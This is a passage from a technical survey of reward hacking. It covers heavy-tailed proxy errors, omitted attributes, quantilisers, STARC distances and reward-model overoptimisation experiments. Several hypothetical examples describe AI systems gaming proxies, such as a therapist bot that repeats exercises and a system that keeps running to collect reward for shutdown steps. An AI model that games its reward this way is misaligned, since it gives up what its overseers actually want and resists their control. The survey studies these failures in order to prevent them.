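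0.001 × ln(0.001 / 10⁻¹²) ≈ 0.02.

If errors exceed 1,000,000 once in 100,000 outputs, the gain is again about 15 and the KL divergence is only 0.0003. The target barely changes, since 99.999% of outputs are the same as before. If the errors were normal with the same standard deviation, a KL divergence of 0.02 could raise the mean by only about 0.17.

The theorem proves that such policies exist but doesn't predict that training will find them. A training process that learns from its own samples would first have to sample an output that appears once in a trillion attempts. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary penalty, reward and KL divergence would more likely grow together, possibly with some benefit to the target. They worry more about a fixed cap on the divergence, because a model that reaches the cap can still raise its reward by making its rare hacks more extreme and letting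 its other outputs get worse.

For light-tailed errors that are independent of the target, they prove the opposite. If the target has no upper limit, developers can raise it as far as they like by relaxing the penalty. A counterexample in the same paper shows that this result depends on independence. The target is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 for candidates whose target lies between −1 and 1, and is zero for everyone else. A score of 6 then almost always belongs to a mediocre candidate with a large error, because candidates whose target is actually 6 are far rarer. As selection pressure increases, the expected target levels off at 1. The paper gives the limit as 0, but selection favours the top of the mediocre range. With either limit, more pressure stops helping. Majka and El-Mhamdi's finding that dependence does no serious harm under light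 tails therefore holds for jointly normal quantities but not for light tails in general.

Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads), and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. Most of the score distributions looked approximately normal, though Starling's distribution for random tokens was ambiguous. They then searched for inputs with extreme scores. A policy that used the best input they found 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in reward, which is very little for a KL divergence of about 13.

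These were small models, and the search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs. Still, the light tails are puzzling, because Gao and colleagues found that true quality fell as they optimised against small reward models. This shouldn't happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues think the errors are probably not independent, and that the outputs with the largest errors also tend to be bad. If so, finding light tails in a reward model rules out only one of the ways it can fail.

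A reward with an upper limit, such as pass or fail, cannot have a heavy upper tail, so it prevents catastrophic Goodhart in this form. It doesn't prevent other failures. In Gans's example, optimisation ruined quality even though no output scored above 0.64. Limiting a reward can also distort it when the target has heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose target is profit. If developers clip the profit to a fixed range, the agent can get the same reward for a large loss as for ruin.

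### Attributes that the proxy omits

A proxy can also differ from true utility because it leaves out things people value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the world by L attributes, all of which people value. True utility rises with each attribute, but the proxy depends on only some of them. A shared resource limit stops all the attributes from growing at once, and each attribute has a minimum value. The optimiser may take any path that eventually makes the proxy as high as the limit allows.

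Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The developers reward only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose the system starts with 2 for each of these and 6 for each of the others, and that the floors are at zero:

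| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6.5 | 2.8 | 13 | 18.6 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the trade is worthwhile because revenue and engagement are scarce. After the second row, the system gives up more than it gains, and it ends below where it started.

If the optimisation converges, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its minimum. Otherwise the optimiser could reduce that attribute slightly, use the freed resources on a rewarded one and raise its score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that true utility can fall below any given level if the minimum is low enough and a condition called compactness holds. Roughly, compactness means that, for any given level of utility, a large enough change to the world in any direction either exceeds the resource limit or takes utility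 below that level. Compactness holds, for example, if the utility each attribute adds per unit of resource keeps falling towards zero as the attribute grows.

The paper also examines what happens if people can change the proxy as work proceeds. The *sensitivity* of an attribute is the extra utility per unit of resource spent on it. At the start of the example, sensitivity is 0.25 for revenue and engagement and about 0.08 for the other two, so rewarding the first pair makes sense. When all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal at 0.1, and the system should stop. If people keep rewarding the most sensitive attributes, each step improves true utility, provided that the system wastes nothing and moves only a short way between updates. If the system can hold all the unrewarded attributes constant and people always reward the most and the least sensitive attributes together, the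 process converges on the best feasible state. If the system may waste resources freely, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition. It is too weak to guarantee harm, because the lower limits on the things people value may be high enough to prevent it. In Neth's example, people value happiness x and beauty y equally, subject to 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and neither can go below zero. Maximising happiness alone leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0. Compactness holds whatever the starting point, but total value falls from 6 to about 4.25 when the start is (3, 3) and rises from 4 to about 4.25 when it is (2, 2).

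It is also too strong, since it excludes every utility function with a lower limit. One can squeeze the same total value into a range between 0 and 1 without changing which states are better than which. The proxy leads to the same bad corner, yet compactness no longer holds. Neth proposes two replacements:

- *Minimal Balance*: every best feasible state keeps some omitted attribute above its floor. Full optimisation of the proxy then never reaches the best state.
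- *Actual Balance*: some omitted attribute is above its floor today, and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. Full optimisation then ends below the starting point.

These are improvements because they don't require that utility can fall forever. Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, so the hard part is deciding whether it holds in a given case. It often seems to. For example, the bookkeeper's software would be worse than no software if it didn't protect customer data at all, however many tests it passed. But all of these results concern the end of a long process, and none shows how soon the decline begins.

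Neth also doubts that updating the proxy is a workable remedy. People who could measure every attribute and its sensitivity would hardly need a proxy. A more modest rule is to stop optimising when things get worse, which requires knowing only the direction of change. Even that can be hard to determine if the damage appears late or has several possible causes.

### Unhackable proxies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether a proxy could be good enough that increasing the expected proxy reward never lowers the expected true reward. They call a proxy *hackable* if some policy has a higher expected proxy reward than another but a lower expected true reward, and *unhackable* if no such pair of policies exists.

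Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, since cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot either definitely cleans a room or definitely doesn't. A plan with a higher proxy score then cleans at least one more of the counted rooms, which makes up for leaving the kitchen dirty. If the robot can also act at random, the same proxy becomes hackable. Cleaning the attic half the time and nothing else scores 0.5 on the proxy and is worth 0.5 to the owner. Always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic 40% of the time scores only 0.4 on the proxy but is worth 1.4 to the owner.

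Skalse and colleagues prove that, among all policies, including those that act at random, an unhackable proxy must either give every policy the same score or rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each situation. If two such sums rank policies differently and neither is constant, some small change in behaviour raises one and lowers the other. The result also holds among only the policies with nearly the best proxy score, or only those that are almost deterministic, because both groups allow small changes in every direction.

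With a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a detail of this theorem, which fails if the policies' action frequencies all lie on a single line. It also extends the impossibility result to world models, the learned simulators that some agents use for planning. On large sets of policies, a simulator whose ranking of policies differs from the true ranking will put some pair in the wrong order, unless it rates all policies equally. A perfect reward function does not prevent this, because the error is in the predicted consequences.

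These results describe the worst case. One reversed pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if the loss is tiny and training would never produce either of them. Skalse and colleagues note that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, but a policy that did so would make the dishwashing reward hackable. By this standard nearly every practical reward is hackable, including one based on real outcomes, so calling a reward hackable does not distinguish dangerous proxies from usable ones. They suggest ignoring small reversals or weighting reversals by how likely training is to encounter them. Other researchers measure the distance between reward functions.

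### Limited optimisation

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study rewards that depend only on outcomes, which makes their work relevant to grounded rewards. They prove a lower bound on how much information about people's true preferences a fixed reward must contain before a very capable agent can safely maximise it:

information ≥ (1 / attainability) × divergence.

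Attainability is a capable agent's best average chance of bringing about any one specific outcome. The divergence grows as safe outcomes become rarer among those an agent with an arbitrary goal would produce. For example, if attainability is one in a billion, the safety threshold is 0.5 and pursuing an arbitrary goal has a value of 0.01, the divergence is 2.3 bits. The reward then needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes, which developers could plausibly supply. The paper reaches a prohibitive figure for a coding agent by supposing that a single safe outcome takes terabytes to specify and that the agent needs millions or billions of such outcomes as alternatives.

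The proof also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of another. Real preferences are more regular, since a person who dislikes one blackout will dislike the next. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes, but to keep the bound large they suppose that a group is no easier to reach than a single outcome within it. They also prove a more hopeful result, Goldilocks' law. However little information developers can supply, some proxy that requires no more than that amount does better than acting without information, as long as the optimisation is weak enough.

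Jessica Taylor, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantiliser as a way to keep optimisation weak. Its guarantee requires no knowledge of what is wrong with the proxy. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent that must make money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash.

Let D(a) be the probability that a trusted source, such as a careful human trader, takes action a. The quantiliser samples from the top fraction q of this distribution by proxy score. Actions in the top fraction become 1/q times as likely as before, and the rest drop to zero. (An action on the boundary falls in between.) So the new probability Q(a) satisfies, for every action,

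Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q.

Now let c(a) be any cost that the proxy overlooks, as long as it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

expected cost under Q ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under D.

With q = 0.01, the quantiliser's expected cost is at most 100 times that of the trusted source. If the trader causes a crash once in a million trades, the quantiliser causes one at most once in 10,000 trades.

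The guarantee works where the KL penalty failed because it limits how much more likely each action can become, while KL divergence is an average over all actions. In the heavy-tailed example, the harmful policy made extreme errors a billion times more likely at a KL divergence of 0.02. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of about 4.6 from its trusted source, more than 200 times as much, but it could make those errors at most 100 times as likely. Similarly, taking the best of n samples makes no output more than n times as likely.

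The factor-of-100 limit gives little protection if the trusted source already does some harm and the harmful actions all score well. The limit also applies to only one choice at a time. Suppose a disaster requires three independent unusual actions in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The trusted source causes it once in a billion attempts. A system that quantilises each action separately could raise each probability to 1 in 10 and cause the disaster once in 1,000 attempts. Quantilising over whole plans restores the factor of 100, but developers then need a trusted source of whole plans.

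The same inequality also limits the benefits of a quantiliser. If the trusted source would find a particular proof once in a million attempts, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 finds it at most once in 10,000 attempts.

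## Proofs about how close a proxy must be to its target

Quantilisers and KL penalties limit how hard a system optimises a flawed proxy. Developers can also improve the proxy, but whether a nearly correct reward produces nearly correct behaviour depends on what "nearly correct" means.

### A small error everywhere

Suppose the proxy is within e of the true reward in every situation the system could reach. The average proxy reward of any policy is then within e of its average true reward. Let P be the policy with the highest proxy reward and T the policy with the highest true reward. Then

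true reward of T ≤ proxy reward of T + e ≤ proxy reward of P + e

≤ true reward of P + 2e.

The middle step holds because no policy has a higher proxy reward than P. So optimising the proxy loses at most 2e per step, and the loss can come close to this limit. For example, if e is 0.1 and two actions are worth 0.59 and 0.41, their proxy rewards could be 0.49 and 0.51. The system then picks the second action and loses 0.18.

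Many algorithms discount later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is, for example, 0.99. An error of e at every step then adds up to e(1 + γ + γ² + …) = e/(1 − γ), and the largest possible loss is 2e/(1 − γ). *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives this argument and also covers a harder case, in which the system mispredicts the results of its actions as well. If a simulator misplaces 1% of the probability at each step and γ is 0.99, its estimate of a policy's value can be wrong by half the maximum possible value, even with a perfect reward function.

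The 2e bound rarely helps in practice because the proxy's error must be small in every situation, including those nobody has seen. If a test suite misjudges one program in a million, giving it a 1 when it deserves a 0, then e is 1. The bound then limits the loss to 2, but the loss can't exceed 1 anyway. If the errors have heavy tails, e isn't finite. In Gans's example with three outputs, the proxy is wrong by up to 0.28, so the bound allows a loss of 0.56. Fully optimising the proxy loses 0.5, because the model produces C instead of A.

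Even a small e can be too large if the policies differ little in true reward. When the best and worst policies differ by only 0.01 per step, an error of 0.006 is enough to make the worst one look best.

### Ties between actions

The bound limits how much reward the system loses, but not how much its behaviour changes. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves that an arbitrarily small change in the reward can change the best behaviour completely if two or more actions tie for best. If no reward changes by more than d, the best achievable total changes by at most d/(1 − γ). But if actions A and B both lead to a total of 10, adding 0.0001 to the reward for B makes it the only best action, and a policy that always chose A must switch to B to remain optimal. Choosing at random among tied actions doesn't prevent the jump. With ten tied actions, a tiny bonus for one of them raises its probability from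 10% to 100%.

When no actions tie for best, small enough changes to the rewards don't alter which one is chosen. If the best action leads to a total at least g higher than any other, changing each reward by less than g(1 − γ)/2 leaves it the best. But ties are common in language, where many wordings are equally good. Xu argues that pass-or-fail rewards make ties even more common, because every route to the right answer gets the same score.

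Developers can use ties deliberately. Xu describes a training method that gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and subtracts 0.0003 for each token by which the reasoning misses a requested length. The model learned to control the length of its reasoning and remained accurate. This fits the theorem only loosely, because missing the length by 1,000 tokens lowers the reward by 0.3, which isn't a tiny change.

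The policy cliff is consistent with the 2e bound, because the bound compares the proxy with the target, while the cliff compares two versions of the proxy. Suppose two programs get all six of the bookkeeper's late fees right, but one also leaks her customer data. They tie on the proxy. If the developers add a bonus of 0.001 for short code and the leaky program is shorter, it now scores highest. Switching to it leaves the old proxy score unchanged and raises the new one by 0.001, but the bookkeeper loses far more, because neither version of the proxy measures the leak. If the proxy had been within e of the target everywhere, the two programs could have differed by at most 2e in true value, so for a small e the choice between them would hardly have mattered.

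Xu also proves that a policy is not optimal for the complete reward if it passes up an action that ties for best on the training reward and does better on what that reward omits. This result is nearly true by definition, and it doesn't show how large the loss is. It is consistent with a study Xu cites, in which researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason. The model's accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 13.6% to 28.4%, but the share of its answers that followed every instruction about format, length and the like fell from 16.0% to 10.5%.

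*Entropy regularisation* smooths the jumps by adding a bonus for randomness. The best policy then gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the total the action leads to and α is the weight of the bonus. With α = 0.1, an advantage of 0.001 gives one of two actions a probability of 50.25%, so moving the advantage to the other action shifts the probabilities by only half a percentage point. Xu proves that the share of probability that moves is at most

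largest change in reward / (2α(1 − γ)).

The drawback is that the system sometimes takes actions it rates as worse. Suppose one action leads to a total of 1 and all others lead to 0, again with α = 0.1. If there are 1,000 bad actions, the system picks one of them 4% of the time. If there are 100,000, roughly the number of tokens in a large language model's vocabulary, that rises to 82%. A smaller α makes bad actions less likely but weakens the guarantee. With α = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, a reward change of 0.0002 could in principle still move all the probability. A KL penalty also smooths the jumps, but it favours what the starting model already did over pure randomness, so bad tokens that were rare tend to stay rare.

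Neither method brings the proxy closer to the target. In the bookkeeper's case, entropy regularisation would make the leaky program appear about half the time instead of always or never.

Xu also tested how sensitive training is to small changes, using a 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 that handles images and text. Three reward models covered safety, human values and general requests. Slightly changing only the safety reward model produced large differences on safety and human-values benchmarks, as did removing about 200 ambiguous prompts from the training data. This is weak evidence for the theorem, because Xu compares single models and acknowledges that results commonly vary between training runs.

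### A small average error

Developers can't check a reward model in every situation, so they measure its average error on a sample. A low average error does not guarantee that a system optimised against the model will have low *regret*, which is the reward it loses by not following the best policy. Researchers call this an *error-regret mismatch*. *STARC* (Skalse, Farnik and colleagues, 2023) explains that a test set measures a reward model's accuracy on only one distribution of data, and optimisation necessarily changes that distribution.

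The mismatch can be severe even for best-of-n sampling, where the system generates n outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. According to *Privacy Without Regret* (2026), the loss can grow roughly in proportion to δ√n, where δ is the reward model's typical (root-mean-square) error. To see where the square root comes from, suppose a reward model scores every output correctly except a worthless one, which the starting model produces once in 10,000 attempts and which gets the top score of 1. The squared error averages 1/10,000, so δ is 0.01. Among 10,000 samples, the worthless output appears at least once 63% of the time, and it is selected whenever it appears. If the other samples include nearly perfect answers, the expected loss is about 0.63, or 0.63 × δ√n. The reward model still scores the selected output above a fresh sample from the starting model 99.99% of the time.

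A low average error does give some protection if optimisation is limited. If the error averages d on the starting model's outputs and the new policy makes no output more than k times as likely, the new average error is at most kd. Quantilisers limit other expected harms in the same way. By the same argument as for the 2e bound, a policy with a higher proxy reward than the starting model can have a true reward at most (k + 1)d lower. With an average error of 0.001, best-of-10 sampling can lower the true reward by at most 0.011. With best-of-10,000 sampling, the limit is about 10, which gives no protection if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

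The same happens if developers know the correlation between proxy and target instead of the average error. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) proves a guarantee that, slightly simplified, is

true gain ≥ ρ × proxy gain − √(1 − ρ²) × √χ².

Here ρ is the correlation under the starting policy, and the gains are in standard deviations. The *chi-squared divergence* χ² measures how far the policy has moved, and it gives great weight to outputs that have become much more likely. If the correlation is 0.9 and proxy scores are normally distributed, choosing the sample with the highest proxy score out of 10 guarantees a true gain of about 0.5. With 100 samples, the formula gives −0.8, so it no longer rules out a loss. The actual result may be much better, since the guarantee covers the worst target with this correlation to the proxy.

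Average error also treats all mistakes alike, although some do much more harm than others. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) distinguishes two harmful kinds. In the first, a bad output has a higher proxy score than the best output, as Gans's output C does. In the second, a bad output gets only a mediocre proxy reward but starts out more likely than the best one, which can slow training down. Suppose the bad output has a starting probability of 10% and a proxy reward of 0.5, while the best has a probability of 0.1% and a reward of 1. Everything else gets 0, so the average reward is about 0.05. Training weights each attempt by its reward minus the average, and it samples the bad output 100 times as often as the best one. At first, it therefore pushes towards the bad output about 47 times as strongly as towards the best one, even though the proxy ranks the best output first.

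### A distance that limits the loss

A better measure of distance would be small exactly when optimising the proxy is safe. The ordinary distance between two reward functions doesn't have this property. Multiplying every reward by 100 moves a function far from the original but leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Multiplying the rewards by 0.001 and by −0.001 gives two functions that are close together but rank all policies in opposite orders.

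Skalse and colleagues define a family of distances called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), which one computes in three steps:

1. Remove differences that cannot affect the ranking of policies, such as potential-based bonuses.
2. Divide each reward function by its overall size, so that units don't matter.
3. Measure the ordinary distance between the results.

The distance is zero exactly when the two functions rank all policies the same way. Now take any two policies and suppose that the proxy rates the second at least as highly as the first. Skalse and colleagues prove that the true reward lost by moving from the first to the second is at most

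U × (best true reward − worst true reward) × distance,

where U is a constant for the environment. They also prove that for some pair of policies the loss is at least L times the same product, where L is another positive constant. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss. Any other distance with both properties must agree with STARC up to constant factors.

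Gans's three outputs show how STARC differs from an average weighted by frequency. Outputs A, B and C have true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and proxy scores of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. For a single repeated choice, the first step can be to subtract each list's mean, and the second to scale each list so that its squares add up to 1. The distance between the results is then exactly √2, on a scale from 0 (the same ranking) to 2 (the opposite ranking), which is the distance expected between two unrelated reward functions. C was too rare to affect the correlation much, but this version of STARC gives it the same weight as A and B.

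Skalse and colleagues tested 223 ways of measuring distance on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small, randomly generated environments. A STARC distance had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual loss, compared with 0.78 for both earlier measures, EPIC and DARD. In a simulated task where an arm reaches for a target, the estimated distances put four alternative reward functions in the expected order. But one of the four was equivalent to the true reward, and its estimated distance was 0.90 instead of 0, probably because sampling noise can only add to the estimate. Researchers can therefore use such estimates to find the closest of several proxies, but not to certify that a proxy is safe.

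The larger obstacle is that calculating the distance requires the true reward function, which developers usually don't have. STARC is therefore more useful for testing reward-learning methods in environments where researchers know the true reward than for checking a reward model before deployment.

### Means mistaken for ends

A proxy can look excellent on most measures and still produce the worst possible behaviour. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, construct an example with three states:

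| State | True reward per step | If the agent moves | If the agent stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | Reaches the intermediate state with probability ε | Remains |
| Intermediate | −1 | Reaches the goal | Remains |
| Goal | M | Returns to the common state | Returns to the common state |

Let M = 100 and ε = 0.001. The right policy is always to move. It spends an average of 1,000 steps in the common state, one in the intermediate state and one at the goal. Each cycle of 1,002 steps earns 100 − 1 = 99, or about 0.1 per step.

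Now suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives 5 for the intermediate state instead of −1, because people recognise that state as progress. An agent that always moves earns a proxy reward of 105 per cycle, or about 0.1 per step. An agent that stays in the intermediate state earns 5 per step. The policy that maximises proxy reward therefore stays there forever and earns a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest possible.

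The correlation between the proxy and the true reward across the three states is 0.999. On data from an agent that follows the right policy, the proxy's average error is only 0.006 per step, because the agent spends one step in 1,002 in the intermediate state. A proxy reward just above 0.1 in that state would be enough to make the agent stay there. The error would then be about 1.1, which is small compared with the goal's reward of 100 but about as large as the difference per step between the best and worst policies, because the agent can reach the goal so rarely. The 2e bound still holds, but it limits the loss only to 2.2 per step, twice the largest loss possible.

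The proxy in this example confuses reward with *value*, which is the future reward that a state leads to. If the common state has a value of 0, the intermediate state has a value of 98.8 and the goal 99.9. The intermediate state is unpleasant in itself but almost as valuable as the goal, because the goal is one step away. Marklund and colleagues say that a proxy *conflates* the two if, apart from its units and zero point, it equals

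(1 − β) × reward + β × value,

with β greater than 0 and at most 1. A proxy reward of 5 in the intermediate state corresponds to a β of about 0.06, and a β of 0.02 is already enough to make the agent stay. They prove that, however small the minimum β, the best proxy policy earns −1 per step once M is large enough and ε small enough.

They also prove that standard preference learning can produce the most extreme form of this error. The usual method applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the reward in two short clips of behaviour, but people also care about where a clip leads. Suppose two one-step clips start in the same state, and a person compares them using the same formula, but with the value of the states where they end in place of reward. To match the person's choices, the reward model must make the difference in reward equal to the difference in value. With unlimited data and enough comparisons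 to link all the states, the learned reward is therefore the value plus a constant. In the three-state example, the intermediate state's learned reward would be 98.8 higher than the common state's. Optimising this reward yields −1 per step whenever M is greater than about 1.001, so the error can occur even when the goal is worth only slightly more than the cost of reaching it.

The theorem assumes idealised judges, who know the exact value of every state under the best policy. With longer clips, the learned reward becomes a mixture of reward and value. But a similar error has appeared in practice. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent must climb a ladder on the way to a key. One agent, trained on a reward model learned from human feedback, climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there.

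Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make an environment sensitive to this mistake:

- Some states have a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
- Other states have a high value and the agent can visit them often, but their true reward is well below average.

Their hypothetical example is an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment begins by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for about a minute, then for longer. A reward model that learned from human therapists' sessions might reward the short exercises for their own sake. A cured patient leaves and provides no more reward, so the system would earn the most by repeating the one-minute exercise indefinitely. Similarly, a system rewarded for steps towards being shut down might keep running to collect more reward. These examples describe the policies that would score highest, and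 trained models may not actually adopt such goals.

The theorem about small β covers only the three-state example, and the authors expect real reward models to mix reward and value less neatly than their definition requires. The two properties are still a useful check. An agent that earns reward at every step of a long task is more exposed than a system scored once at the end of each attempt, which cannot collect the same reward again by waiting.

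One remedy is a potential-based bonus, which rewards increases in value instead of value itself. In the three-state example, the agent would receive a bonus of 98.8 on entering the intermediate state, nothing for staying there, 1.1 on reaching the goal and −99.9 on returning to the common state. The bonuses cancel over each cycle, so they don't change which policy is best. The remedy requires good estimates of value. Marklund and colleagues cite experiments in which agents did poorly when a learned reward only approximated a related quantity, the advantage of each action over the best one.

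*Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes another remedy, which is to change the assumption about how people choose. The reward model scores each clip by the reward in it plus the value of its final state, and learns reward and value separately from people's choices. One-step comparisons from the same starting state can't separate the two, because the reward cancels out of the formula and leaves only the values. Even with better data, perfect separation may be too difficult, and the three-state example shows that confusing reward and value even slightly can do harm. Chess avoids the problem because people can specify the goal without mentioning any means of reaching it. A win is worth 1, a loss is worth −1 and every other position is worth 0, even though keeping a queen helps a player win.

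## Experiments in which the true score is known

Several of the guarantees above require developers to know how far the proxy is from the target. Usually they can't find out, because they can't score the target. Researchers get round this in experiments by choosing a target that they can score:

1. Choose a trusted score, often called the *gold* score, to play the part of the target.
2. Build an imperfect copy of it to serve as the proxy.
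3. Optimise a system against the proxy alone.
4. Score the system both ways as optimisation pressure increases, and plot the two curves.

The gold score never affects training, so the gap between the curves measures the Goodhart effect directly.

### A large reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues carried out the founding study for language models. They needed more human judgements than they could afford, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its score, the "gold" score, as the true one. This model picked the better answer in 100,000 pairs written by a language model. The researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these choices and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning.

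One prompt was a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? Among 10 samples, the answer that scored highest on the smaller of two proxies often used in the experiments was "A sponge". Among 100 samples, it was a sentence about tornadoes, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score from 0.48 to −0.34. Scores on single prompts are erratic, but averages over many prompts gave smooth curves, in which the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell.

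Two formulas fit the gold curves well. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model,

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d).

The starting model scores zero, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. Roughly, α describes how fast the gold score rises and β how strongly the proxy's errors lower it. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, a KL divergence of about 6. It then predicted the results for up to 60,000 samples, a KL divergence of about 10, which is good evidence that the formula does more than fit the data used to choose it.

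### Where the curves peak

The best-of-n curve has a slope of α − 2βd, which is zero at

d = α / (2β), where the gold score is α² / (4β).

The curve peaks at a distance of α/(2β), which a caption in the paper mistakenly gives as the highest score. It returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large.

The reinforcement learning curve has a slope of α − β − β ln d, which is zero at

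d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gold score is β × d.

It returns to zero at e times this distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence.

In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for every proxy, while β fell as the proxies grew. Because the position of the peak depends exponentially on α/β, a modest improvement in the proxy can allow much more optimisation. For illustration, let α be 0.6:

| β | KL divergence at the peak | Gold score at the peak | KL divergence where the gain is gone |
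|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16 | 1.0 | 122 |
| 0.20 | 55 | 1.5 | 403 |

More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons didn't improve the gold score, but training once on 8,000 did.

A language model with 6 billion parameters reached its peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion, though a more capable model might be expected to exploit the proxy sooner. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also about the same for both models. The larger model had less to gain because it started out better. This comparison covered only two sizes.

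The KL penalty made training settle at a smaller KL divergence but did not raise the gold score at any given divergence. It therefore achieved nothing more than stopping early would have, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same effect, so a limit that is safe for one method may not suit the other.

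Retraining the reward model on fresh judgements looked more promising in theory. If α and β stay the same each time, splitting the same total distance d into k rounds raises the final gold score by β × d × ln k. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, so each additional round adds less than the one before, as Wang and colleagues also note.

### Revisions with newer models and methods

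The gold score has also risen and then fallen in other kinds of training. Direct alignment methods train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as the gold score and found that the reinforcement learning formula fits these methods too. A quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well, so the exact form is uncertain. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) used a checklist of criteria as the reward and found that a medical model's gold score peaked around step 240 while the proxy score kept rising.

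An imperfect proxy can produce other shapes. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes theoretical cases in which true quality rises throughout, falls from the start, or falls and then recovers. Random errors can be nearly harmless. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), flipping 10% of the grades on maths answers did no measurable harm, while rewarding only the format of the answers lost most of the improvement that exact grading produced.

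Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied the effect of the amount of training data, for which the 2022 work had found no clean formula. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons, then recorded the best gold score each proxy could reach by selecting among up to 8,192 answers. This peak rose almost linearly with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, ln M fitted about as well. Returns diminish quickly under either formula. Going from 600 comparisons to 360,000 raises √(ln M) by only 41%.

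Their theory explains why. If gold scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of σ,

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(KL, ln(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. With 300,000 comparisons and a p of 1%, the logarithm is 8.7, so a KL divergence above that doesn't raise the limit. The bound doesn't explain why the gold score falls after its peak. To show that developers can come close to the limit, the proof uses an ideal proxy that makes the best possible estimate from the data, and optimising such a proxy harder never hurts on average. The experiments selected and reweighted finished answers, so they did not test reinforcement learning itself.

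In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found that choosing a reward model by its accuracy on a test set, as developers often do, can mislead them. The researchers trained a gold model with 32 billion parameters on Reddit votes for short stories, then trained smaller AI judges on its choices. At every size, judges that reasoned in writing before choosing agreed with the gold model more often than judges that only gave an answer. But when the researchers used the judges to train other models to write stories, the answer-only judges produced the higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. One reasoning judge also produced a better writer when its accuracy was 79.2% than after further training had raised its accuracy to 82.3%.

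Larger judges generally trained better writers, even when the judge was already larger than the writer. The advantage of answer-only judges is less certain, because the gold model was itself an answer-only judge from the same family and may have shared their biases. When Raychev and colleagues had a different AI judge compare 80 pairs of stories, it chose the answer-only side in 42, close to the 40 expected by chance.

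### Exact scores in small environments

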